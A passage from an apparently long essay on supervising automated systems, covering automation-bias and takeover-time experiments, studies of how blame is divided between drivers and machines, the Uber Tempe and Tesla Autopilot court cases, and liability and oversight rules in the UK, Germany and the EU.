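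Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, which means using a machine's prompts as a substitute for looking and thinking.

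On average, the students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They still relied on it heavily, so warning operators that a machine makes mistakes may not be enough to make them check it.

The aid still improved overall performance in this task. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the others. With the aid, students gave about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on events where it failed. But this comparison counts all mistakes equally. If mistakes on the events where the aid failed had done twice as much damage as mistakes on ordinary events, the students would have done better without it.

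Adding a second supervisor may not help much. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and her colleagues found that pairs of students were as likely as students working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. Training about automation bias led students to follow fewer wrong instructions, but not to miss fewer events. The result for pairs makes it less certain that a second operator would have noticed the pedestrian in Tempe.

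### Taking over a car

Much of the research on supervising machines measures how quickly drivers take control of an automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all of them in driving simulators. The studies measured the time from a request to take over, or from the start of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds. Averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown.

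Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which makes it easier to identify causes:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Doing a visual task with both hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Getting a request to take over, compared with no request | 0.58 seconds shorter |
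| Taking over for the second time, compared with the first | 1.00 second shorter |

The delay caused by holding a device is large compared with the time operators often have. In the warehouse, Mara would have had about two seconds to spare if she had been watching only screen seven, and a delay of 1.33 seconds would have used up two-thirds of that.

Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. They took an average of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, such as a collision less than about eight seconds away, and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. So a slow takeover doesn't prove that the driver couldn't have been faster, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. A driver who is about to crash already has a strong reason to hurry, because she is in physical danger. The threat of liability probably adds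 little at that moment, though it may influence whether she picks up her phone a minute before the emergency. It could matter more to someone like Mara, who is in no physical danger at her desk.

Average takeover times can make a system look safer than it is. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers may take much longer than the mean, and that collisions come from these outliers. Suppose nine out of ten drivers take over in 2.2 seconds and the other takes 7 seconds. The average is 2.68 seconds, close to the meta-analysis's average, but if each driver has only five seconds to take over, the slowest one crashes. Martens and Zhang also point out that the meta-analysis covers how quickly people took over, not how well they drove afterwards.

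Another problem is that an operator on the road may meet a particular failure only once, and so get no practice at handling it. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover, no doubt partly because they now expected one.

A driver can also watch the road and still not act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018), 106 drivers in three test-track experiments supervised a car whose automation worked very reliably for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to avoid. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

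Victor and colleagues attribute these crashes to a mismatch between what the drivers expected and what the car could do. The drivers saw the object but didn't understand in time that they needed to act, presumably because a car that had handled everything for half an hour seemed likely to handle this too. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, similarly found that drivers supervising automation braked or steered later, and with less time left before a collision, than drivers who were driving themselves. But the automation had no consistent effect on how soon they first looked at a hazard.

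These results bear on the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator could probably have prevented the Tempe crash or made it less severe. The NTSB was right to say "probably" if professional safety drivers resemble the people on the test track, because a substantial minority might have watched the car hit the pedestrian. Safety drivers may do better because they have more training and know that they are testing an unfinished system, but they also supervise for much longer than 30 minutes.

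The same results weaken the case that cameras and steering-wheel sensors can fully solve inattention. A camera that chimes when a driver looks away would have been very useful in Tempe, but it can't detect that a driver looking straight at an obstacle expects the car to stop.

### Checking the work of AI systems

People increasingly supervise software that produces answers or decisions, often with more time than a driver has but also more material to check. In Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, four small groups of specialists in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake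 the system tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades.

The workshops show how a reasonable-sounding duty to "check the AI's work" can become a task that nobody has time to do properly. A user who approves a software agent's commands all afternoon has a similar problem. The workshops were meant to produce design ideas, so we can't use them to estimate how many errors each approach catches.

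Reliance may also grow with use. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an article in Tech Policy Press, describes its author's research, in which systems that give direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear, but the direction is consistent with the older experiments on pilots' aids.

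Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, suggest assessing human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is a stricter test than asking whether a person was present and had a button to press. They warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, which is close to Elish's worry about moral crumple zones. They also distinguish the person who checks outputs as they appear from people who study a system's errors over days or weeks and can retrain or redesign it. When the checker has only 15 seconds per answer, the slower kind of oversight may prevent more mistakes.

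For our purposes, the most useful idea in this literature is a list of four requirements from Sterz and colleagues, which Faas and colleagues adopt. An effective overseer needs:

- causal power, meaning some way to intervene;
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to recognise a risk and reduce it;
- self-control, which she may lose if she is exhausted or drunk;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do the job properly.

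The threat of a sanction mainly affects an overseer's intentions. It can also support her self-control, for example by giving her a reason to sleep before a night shift. It doesn't reconnect a stop button or teach her what the vision software gets wrong, although an overseer who fears being sued may ask her employer for a working button and for training.

### Making supervisors accountable

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, is the best-known experiment on whether accountability makes people better supervisors. The researchers used simulated flights with an imperfect automated aid and varied what participants were accountable for. People held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. Accountability for narrower goals did not have the same benefit.

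This result makes sense if accountability directs attention as well as increasing effort. Someone who expects to be asked how well she tracked a moving target has a reason to watch the target, and may look at the gauges less. If a warehouse disciplines Mara for late deliveries but rarely asks about near-collisions, that accountability probably makes her a worse supervisor.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick traced the two kinds of error to different causes. People missed events the aid didn't announce because they had become less vigilant. They followed its wrong instructions partly because they didn't take other information into account, and partly because they believed the aid had better judgment than they did.

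Professional pilots responded differently. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation bias*, pilots of highly automated aircraft flew scenarios in which they could make the same two kinds of error. Imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. But in an analysis done afterward, pilots who *felt* accountable for their performance had checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

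The study can't show whether employers would benefit from making operators feel accountable, because Mosier and colleagues did not assign pilots to feel that way. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check her instruments without one causing the other. Imposed accountability may have had no effect because pilots already answer for their flying throughout their careers, and a researcher's request to justify a simulated flight adds little to that. Students who take part to meet a course requirement have much less at stake to begin with. If this is right, the experiments with students overstate how much extra care a new penalty would produce in people who already risk their jobs and reputations.

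A smaller experiment found that accountability helped when the machine was unreliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable. Accountability apparently led them to depend less on bad advice, which they could do because they could also identify targets by looking harder at the screen.

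That condition seems important for deciding when a threat will work. Suppose that Mara pays attention half the time, and that a penalty would make her pay attention all the time. Her chance of seeing the danger in time would rise, at best, from one in four to one in two with four screens, and from one in twelve to one in six with twelve. The same penalty and the same increase in effort would therefore prevent three times as many injuries when she has four screens. Giving her four screens without any penalty would prevent more injuries than penalising her for mistakes with twelve.

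An experiment could test this by varying both the penalty for a missed failure and the time available to catch it. If the penalty helped only when people had enough time, it would be working by making them try harder. If people also found ways to need less time, for example by learning which failures were most common, it would be increasing their ability too. The accountability experiments described here don't separate these two effects. They also tested something milder than liability, because participants had to justify their decisions to a researcher but didn't face a lawsuit or a criminal charge.

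A harsher penalty could also make people defensive. Mara can protect herself by stopping a robot whenever anything looks slightly odd. This slows the warehouse down but is fairly safe, so some extra stops may be worthwhile. But a motorway driver who brakes for every shadow she is unsure about may cause a collision behind her. Researchers therefore need to count unnecessary interventions as well as missed failures, or they may mistake nervousness for better supervision.

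### Whom observers blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues ran five studies in which Americans read about a car that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and could intervene. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much blame each driver deserved on a 100-point scale, and in the first three studies they also rated how much each had caused the death.

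In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly steered into the pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on the driver who made the mistake, whether human or machine. In the first study, making the mistake raised a driver's rating by about 64 points.

In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, much as in Tempe. Both had made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more. The difference varied a great deal between studies:

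| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A short description | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | A short description | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic newspaper article | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | A realistic newspaper article | 2.6 points |

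Awad and colleagues expect juries to be too lenient towards car makers when both drivers err, so they argue that governments should set safety standards instead of leaving them to the courts. The first two studies give this argument some support. The last gives it much less, although it had the largest and most representative sample. Its 2.6-point difference is statistically significant but small when both drivers get ratings in the sixties, and jurors would find it hard to notice.

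Participants gave machines lower ratings when they shared control with a human. They rated a driving machine 68 when another machine monitored it, but 57 when a human monitored it, although the machine made the same mistake. The second study found a similar drop, from 76 for a fully automated car to 60 for an automated car with a human supervisor. The rating fell to 49 when the human drove and the machine only monitored.

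A developer that cares about its reputation may benefit from having a human supervisor even if the supervisor rarely prevents anything. It doesn't need to intend this. It may add an operator because it sincerely believes in human oversight, then find after an accident that the public is angrier with the operator than it would have been with the developer if there had been no operator.

### Blame and the ability to intervene

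The five studies left open whether the human driver could have avoided the crash. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this matters to observers. In the study, 250 people each read one of five stories about a car that had driven itself well for a long time. The car then encountered an unfamiliar situation and signalled the driver to take over immediately, but the driver failed to do so and the car crashed.

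In one story, the driver had been paying full attention. In the others, the driver had been distracted for a short or long time, either by choice, such as by looking for a podcast, or because their mind had wandered. Participants rated how aware the driver was, how able the driver was to intervene, and how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were.

By the study's estimates, participants rated distracted drivers' ability to take over about 23 points lower than attentive drivers', on a 100-point scale. Yet they held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible, and they didn't shift responsibility to the car or its manufacturer. Overall, they rated the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less.

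Niek Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because responsibility should fall when control does. That principle is too simple for the driver who chose to look for a podcast. She gave up some of her control, and we can trace her responsibility back to that choice, as we do with a drunk driver. Participants may have reasoned this way when they blamed her more.

The explanation fits the daydreaming driver less well. People have some control over their thoughts, but much less than over whether they open an app, and the driving experiments suggest that attention fades without anyone deciding to let it. Yet participants didn't blame daydreamers significantly less. Daydreamers got an estimated 4 or so points less blame, with a margin from 10 points less to 2 points more, so the study can't rule out a modest difference.

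The stories also don't say how many seconds the driver had. A participant who read that an attentive driver "fails to take over control" might reasonably have assumed that taking over was possible. Someone who read that the car gave two seconds' notice, and that drivers in experiments take 2.7 seconds on average, might have answered differently. Other studies that Niek Beckers and colleagues review suggest that when a car has no pedals, steering wheel or override button, the public shifts responsibility from the person inside to the car or its manufacturer. Observers seem to notice a lack of controls more readily than a lack of time to use them.

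The gap in blame between driver and car is far larger here than in Awad and colleagues' national sample, 65 points compared with 2.6. The wording of the stories probably explains part of this. In Niek Beckers's stories, the car detected that it needed help and requested it, so the driver made the last and most obvious mistake, whereas in Awad's, both drivers failed to avoid a pedestrian. This is a good reason not to treat either figure as a general measure of how much extra blame humans receive. It also means that a developer could affect how the public divides blame by adding a takeover request, even one that comes too late to be useful.

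### Delegating to a machine

People who choose to use a machine may also escape some of the punishment for what it does. In a laboratory experiment, Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found that decision-makers could avoid punishment for harm more easily by delegating a task to a machine than by delegating it to another person (*Hiding Behind Machines*, 2022).

In the driving studies, the human got more blame than the machine, but the people in those experiments had a different job. A driver who supervises a car is present at the accident and visibly fails to stop it, whereas someone who hands over a task is further away when the harm happens and can more easily seem uninvolved. If both findings hold outside the laboratory, the manager who decided to use robots may get little blame while Mara, whom the manager assigned to watch the screens, gets much of it. That would be a poor way to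 prevent harm, because the manager usually has more control over how dangerous the work is.

### What judgments of blame can tell us

Ratings from members of the public help predict how juries, customers and voters may react, and so what consequences an operator or a company may face. These predictions are imperfect because participants spend a few minutes on an invented story, whereas jurors hear evidence from both sides, receive legal instructions and argue with one another. News coverage of a real death can also make people angrier than a survey does.

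Even if we could predict a jury's verdict perfectly, we wouldn't know from that whether the operator deserved it. Her responsibility depends on what she knew and what she could do in the time she had, and people's ratings don't change either. The ratings also vary with things that seem irrelevant to what a party did, such as whether a human or another machine was monitoring the machine that drove. Philosophers who think that responsibility grows out of our practices of resentment and gratitude may give public attitudes more weight, though they would presumably look at settled practices rather than answers to an online survey.

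It isn't clear what participants mean when they blame a car. Awad and colleagues suggest that participants may want to punish the company behind the car, or may mean only that the car caused the death, as we might blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes.

The ratings are more directly useful for studying incentives. Deterrence depends on how much an operator can reduce her expected blame by being careful. In the Delft study, once a crash had happened, an attentive driver received only about 10 points less blame than a distracted one. Avoiding the crash is still the best way to avoid blame, so a driver has a reason to pay attention if doing so usually prevents crashes. But if she thinks she couldn't prevent most crashes, public blame gives her only a weak reason to keep trying.

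Blame could also discourage a human monitor from intervening. The regression estimates from Awad and colleagues' first study imply a blame rating of about 85 for a monitor who wrongly takes over and kills someone, compared with about 76 for one who fails to take over when she should. A monitor who is unsure whether the machine is right would therefore get slightly less blame for doing nothing. The researchers speculate that drivers might learn to leave a machine's mistakes uncorrected so that the machine gets the blame. The blame ratings don't show whether anyone does this, and a driver who might die in the crash has an obvious reason to correct the machine.

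### From short experiments to long jobs

In the experiments on blame, observers hold an operator responsible largely because she was there and could have intervened. But the experiments on supervision suggest that paying attention is not always enough to prevent a crash. On the test track, more than a quarter of drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it with their hands on the wheel. Jurors who have never supervised a machine for hours may not know how common this is, so expert evidence could significantly help an operator's defence.

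Laboratory tasks probably understate the problem of complacency. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid failed 12 times in a little over an hour. The operator in Tempe had completed her route 73 times before the crash. Someone who sees a machine succeed for months has much more reason to relax than a student who catches it making a mistake early in the session. Study participants also know that researchers are watching them, and many must suspect that something is about to go wrong.

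The experiments on accountability have the same problem. Students who expect to justify their decisions can be confident that somebody will look at them, whereas Uber's operators had no such assurance. The experiments may therefore show what accountability can do when checks are reliable, but overstate its effect in a company that rarely checks.

Deployers could run longer and more realistic tests during ordinary work. Airports already test security staff in a similar way, by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags and recording who notices them. A company that asks people to review the work of software agents could insert known, harmless errors into that work and vary the workload, the pay for catching an error and the penalty for missing one. It would learn how often its supervisors catch mistakes after six months in the job, and whether a penalty helps them catch more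 or only leads them to reject more good work.

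## Court cases and laws on who is liable

Prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the Tempe crash, with negligent homicide in September 2020, two and a half years after the car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The charge carried a possible prison sentence. On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

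### Two prosecuted drivers

According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer said Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The two sides also disagreed about what she was looking at. Her lawyers said a television show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. If so, Uber's messaging program was part of the distraction. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide which account was right or how much an attentive operator could have done.

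Uber itself never faced a criminal charge. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a prior working relationship with Uber, so they asked the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, to review the case. Polk (2019) concluded in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons in the letter, and her office offered no further explanation (Jones Day, 2019).

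We can only guess at Polk's reasons. Prosecutors usually have to connect a company's crime to the conduct and state of mind of particular people, and responsibility for Uber's failings was spread among many managers. Polk also wrote her letter eight months before the NTSB adopted its final findings about those failings. In it, she asked for an expert to work out what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", but made no similar request about what Uber's managers could have foreseen.

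Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Under vicarious liability, the family would normally have had a claim against Uber for Vasquez's inattention, even if Uber's managers had done nothing wrong.

The second prosecution concerned Autopilot, a Tesla driver-assistance system that steers and controls the car's speed while the driver supervises. On 29 December 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot left a freeway near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people in it. In October 2021 prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first motorist in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving a partially automated driving system.

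Riad pleaded no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison, but in June 2023 a judge gave him probation. His sentence also included 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service, according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla 'Autopilot' crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*.

That December, a court set Riad's restitution at a little over $23,000. Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023) quotes a lawyer for one victim's family, who called this "a very small amount of the damages". On the same day, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to fix the system meant to check that drivers were paying attention. The lawyer thought the recall would probably have prevented the crash if it limited Autopilot to controlled-access highways. The families had also sued Tesla,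 which settled in September 2025.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla home on Autopilot along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He was on a call with an airline to book a flight when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

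McGee settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum, but the case against Tesla went to trial. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jurors valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million.

They also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

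The plaintiffs argued that three missing features made the car defective:

- *A restriction on location.* Tesla's instructions told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic, but the software let McGee use it elsewhere.
- *Better monitoring of the driver.* The car checked for hands on the steering wheel, which is a poor test of whether anyone is watching the road.
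- *Braking for hazards outside the lane.* The automatic emergency braking did not respond to objects like the parked Tahoe.

If a driver kept ignoring warnings to pay attention, the Tesla recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot, but the driver could turn it back on by shifting into park and then drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the drive that ended in the crash, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. One expert for the plaintiffs said that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Like Uber, where 18 operators had been caught using phones, Tesla could have known well before the death that supervision was failing, and in Tesla's case the warning signs concerned the driver who later crashed.

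In its request to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the only cause. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla added that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

McGee's admission shows that his inattention was a but-for cause, but doesn't rule out a second one. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, he might not have looked away to find a phone. Jurors could reasonably believe this, though nobody can test it, and people without Autopilot also reach for their phones. Chockler and Halpern's measure could give both causes a score of 1, but the jurors had to make the shares add up to 100%.

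Tesla's defence was stronger on braking than on where Autopilot could be used. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and another car may hit it from behind. Uber's engineers also worried about false alarms. But blocking Autopilot where the manual already forbids it would take away few uses that Tesla intended.

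Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July the business coalition filed its brief, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed another in Tesla's support (Ifeng Tech, 2026). The appeal appears to be still pending in December 2026, more than seven and a half years after the crash.

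The main issues in the appeal are whether Tesla is liable at all and whether the punitive damages are too high. Under the Florida precedent that Tesla cites, punitive damages against a manufacturer require a disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter". The plaintiffs pointed to Tesla's record of crashes and to statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that exaggerated what Autopilot could do. Tesla replies that these statements were mostly about future cars and that its designs met or exceeded industry standards.

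Tesla also says that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes. This cap would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million. If the court accepted all of Tesla's arguments about the amount but still held it liable, the total would be at most about $46 million. Before the trial, Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million.

### Settlements and delay

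Tesla usually avoids such verdicts by settling. In April 2024, a day before the trial was due to start, it settled with the family of Walter Huang, an engineer who died in a 2018 crash while using Autopilot. In September 2025, weeks after the Miami verdict, it settled two cases over fatal crashes in California, including Riad's.

Tesla continued to settle lawsuits in 2026. In April it settled with a Florida family hours before a trial about a disabled speed limiter, though the family's claim against the dead driver's estate remained open, according to EVXL's *Tesla Settles Florida Teen Wrongful Death Case Hours Before Trial* (2026). In September it settled over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose car had hit a parked fire engine in 2023 with Autopilot on. The judge had already ruled that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading" and that the family could sue over some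 of Musk's statements, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). A jury would have had to decide whether those statements led Martinez to trust the car too much.

The terms of these settlements are secret, so outsiders don't know how much Tesla paid. No jury decides how to divide the fault, and internal documents that a trial would have made public may stay private. The remaining verdicts are a poor sample of the claims against Tesla. Tesla won two trials over Autopilot crashes in California in 2023, and in one of them the driver had been drinking. If Tesla tends to settle the cases it expects to lose, its trial record makes Autopilot look less dangerous than the full set of claims would.

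Settlements are not always quick either:

| Crash | Outcome | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, March 2018 | Vasquez sentenced, July 2023 | 5 years 4 months |
| Huang, March 2018 | Tesla settled, April 2024 | 6 years |
| Benavides, April 2019 | Verdict against Tesla, August 2025 | 6 years 3 months |
| Riad, December 2019 | Riad sentenced, June 2023 | 3 years 6 months |
| Riad, December 2019 | Tesla settled, September 2025 | 5 years 9 months |
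| Martinez, February 2023 | Tesla settled, September 2026 | 3 years 7 months |

Some of the delay comes from the parties and some from the courts. The Benavides family sued Tesla two years after the crash, and the case took over four more years to reach a verdict. Criminal cases can start much faster. Police in Texas arrested the driver in the house crash after 12 days. A developer may well have replaced its software many times before a court rules on the version that caused the harm.

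### Why liability doesn't simply follow control

Vasquez and McGee could each probably have prevented a death by watching the road, so control partly explains their legal outcomes. But courts decide whether a defendant broke a particular legal duty, and they can judge only defendants whom someone has sued or charged.

A driver has a simple duty to watch the road, and a camera or phone record can show that she broke it, but a company that removes a second operator breaks no such simple rule. Plaintiffs in a product liability case can win without showing that the developer had more control than the driver. In Florida, they can prove either that the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This is why one company can escape criminal charges over a crash while another owes $243 million for a crash that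 was mostly the driver's fault.

What a developer owes in damages also depends on who was hurt, even when its control over the design is the same. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver. In most states, a plaintiff who bears most of the fault can't recover damages, so a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing from Tesla, while a bystander injured by the same car in the same way could still recover.

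The rules for dividing damages among defendants also vary. In Florida each party generally pays only its own share, so the Benavides plaintiffs couldn't collect McGee's 67% from Tesla. In a state where every wrongdoer is liable for the full loss, they could have pursued Tesla for all $129 million in compensation, minus an allowance for McGee's settlement. In an earlier trial over the Florida speed limiter crash, Tesla's share of the $10.5 million in damages was 1%, or about $105,000.

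Plaintiffs also have a practical reason to sue the developer, since most drivers could never pay $129 million. A lawsuit therefore tends to produce a lot of evidence about the company's choices, whereas in a criminal case against the driver, those choices come up mainly when the defense argues for a lighter sentence.

### Laws for self-driving cars

Legislators can also change who has the duty to watch the road. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for a "user-in-charge", a person in a position to control a car while an authorised self-driving feature drives it. She is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or careless driving. She is still responsible for other matters, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts.

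Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving car can ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. If she doesn't do so within a set period, she loses her immunity from prosecution for how the car drives, so she can watch a film but can't go to sleep. The company that obtained the authorisation is responsible for how the car drives itself, and a regulator can fine it or suspend the authorisation. Managers may face criminal charges if the company gives the regulator false safety information. The Act also makes it an offence to market a driver-assistance system in a way that could mislead people into thinking the car drives itself, which was one of the complaints about Tesla's marketing of Autopilot. The government has been aiming to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

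Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the people injured. They don't have to prove a defect in the software before getting paid. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

Germany leaves more responsibility with the driver. Since 2017, its Road Traffic Act has allowed a driver to turn her attention away from the road while a highly automated system drives. But she must stay alert enough to take over when the system signals her to, or when it is obvious that the system can no longer drive properly. After a crash, the law presumes that she was at fault unless she proves otherwise. The car's keeper, usually its owner, is strictly liable, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. The limit on the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries is €10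 million if an automated system was driving, double the usual amount.

A 2021 amendment to German law covers cars that need no driver within approved areas. Someone must act as "technical supervisor", a job similar to Mara's, but the supervisor does not have to watch every vehicle continuously. Her main duties begin when a vehicle signals a problem, and she must then assess the manoeuvre it proposes or switch the system off. This fits the experimental findings on human attention much better than a duty to watch twelve screens. Its weakness is that a machine may not detect its own mistake. Mara's robot would have sent no signal, because its software detected only packaging. Under the German approach, that failure would be a reason to hold the keeper or the manufacturer liable rather than the supervisor.

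When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn in 2025, they couldn't issue a citation because the car had no driver. Since 1 July 2026, police in the state have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice is separate from an ordinary traffic fine, and the department can use it when deciding whether to restrict or suspend a company's permit.

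The British immunity would not have protected Vasquez, Riad or McGee, because Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot both needed a person to watch the road. Lawmakers have given relief to people who no longer have to supervise constantly. That is fair, but people who must supervise a machine that nearly always works remain fully exposed to liability, even though they have one of the hardest jobs.

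### The European Union's product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so an injured person need only prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release, so a developer can't escape liability merely because the system learned the harmful behaviour itself. For compensation, this closes much of Matthias's gap.

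The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect when the developer holds the records. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

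For operators, the most important rule may be that a manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't shrink when someone else also contributed to the harm. If the Benavides crash had happened under this directive and a court had found the car defective, Tesla could not have reduced the compensation it owed the victims by arguing that McGee also contributed to the crash. It could have tried to recover part of the money from him afterwards. The court could also have reduced or refused compensation for McGee's own injuries if he was at fault.

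The directive doesn't cover claims that an operator or deployer was careless. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some of those claims easier to prove. For example, if a company breached a duty of care in using an AI system, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A worker who wanted to sue Mara or her manager for negligence would therefore have to rely on national law, which varies by country.

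### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates the oversight itself. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or that banks use to assess a person's credit. Under Article 14, the provider (the Act's usual term for a developer) must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

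- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

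The list resembles the requirements for an effective overseer that Faas and colleagues adopt, but it has an important omission, since neither article sets a minimum time for each decision or a maximum number of systems per person. A regulator could argue that 15 seconds per answer, or two seconds per screen, makes oversight ineffective, but the deployer would know this in advance only if guidance or a technical standard made it clear. Being "aware" of automation bias is also a modest protection, since Skitka's students missed as many events after training about it.

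These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed in 2026 to postpone them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval. Cars and aircraft fall under separate safety laws, so Articles 14 and 26 don't apply to them directly.

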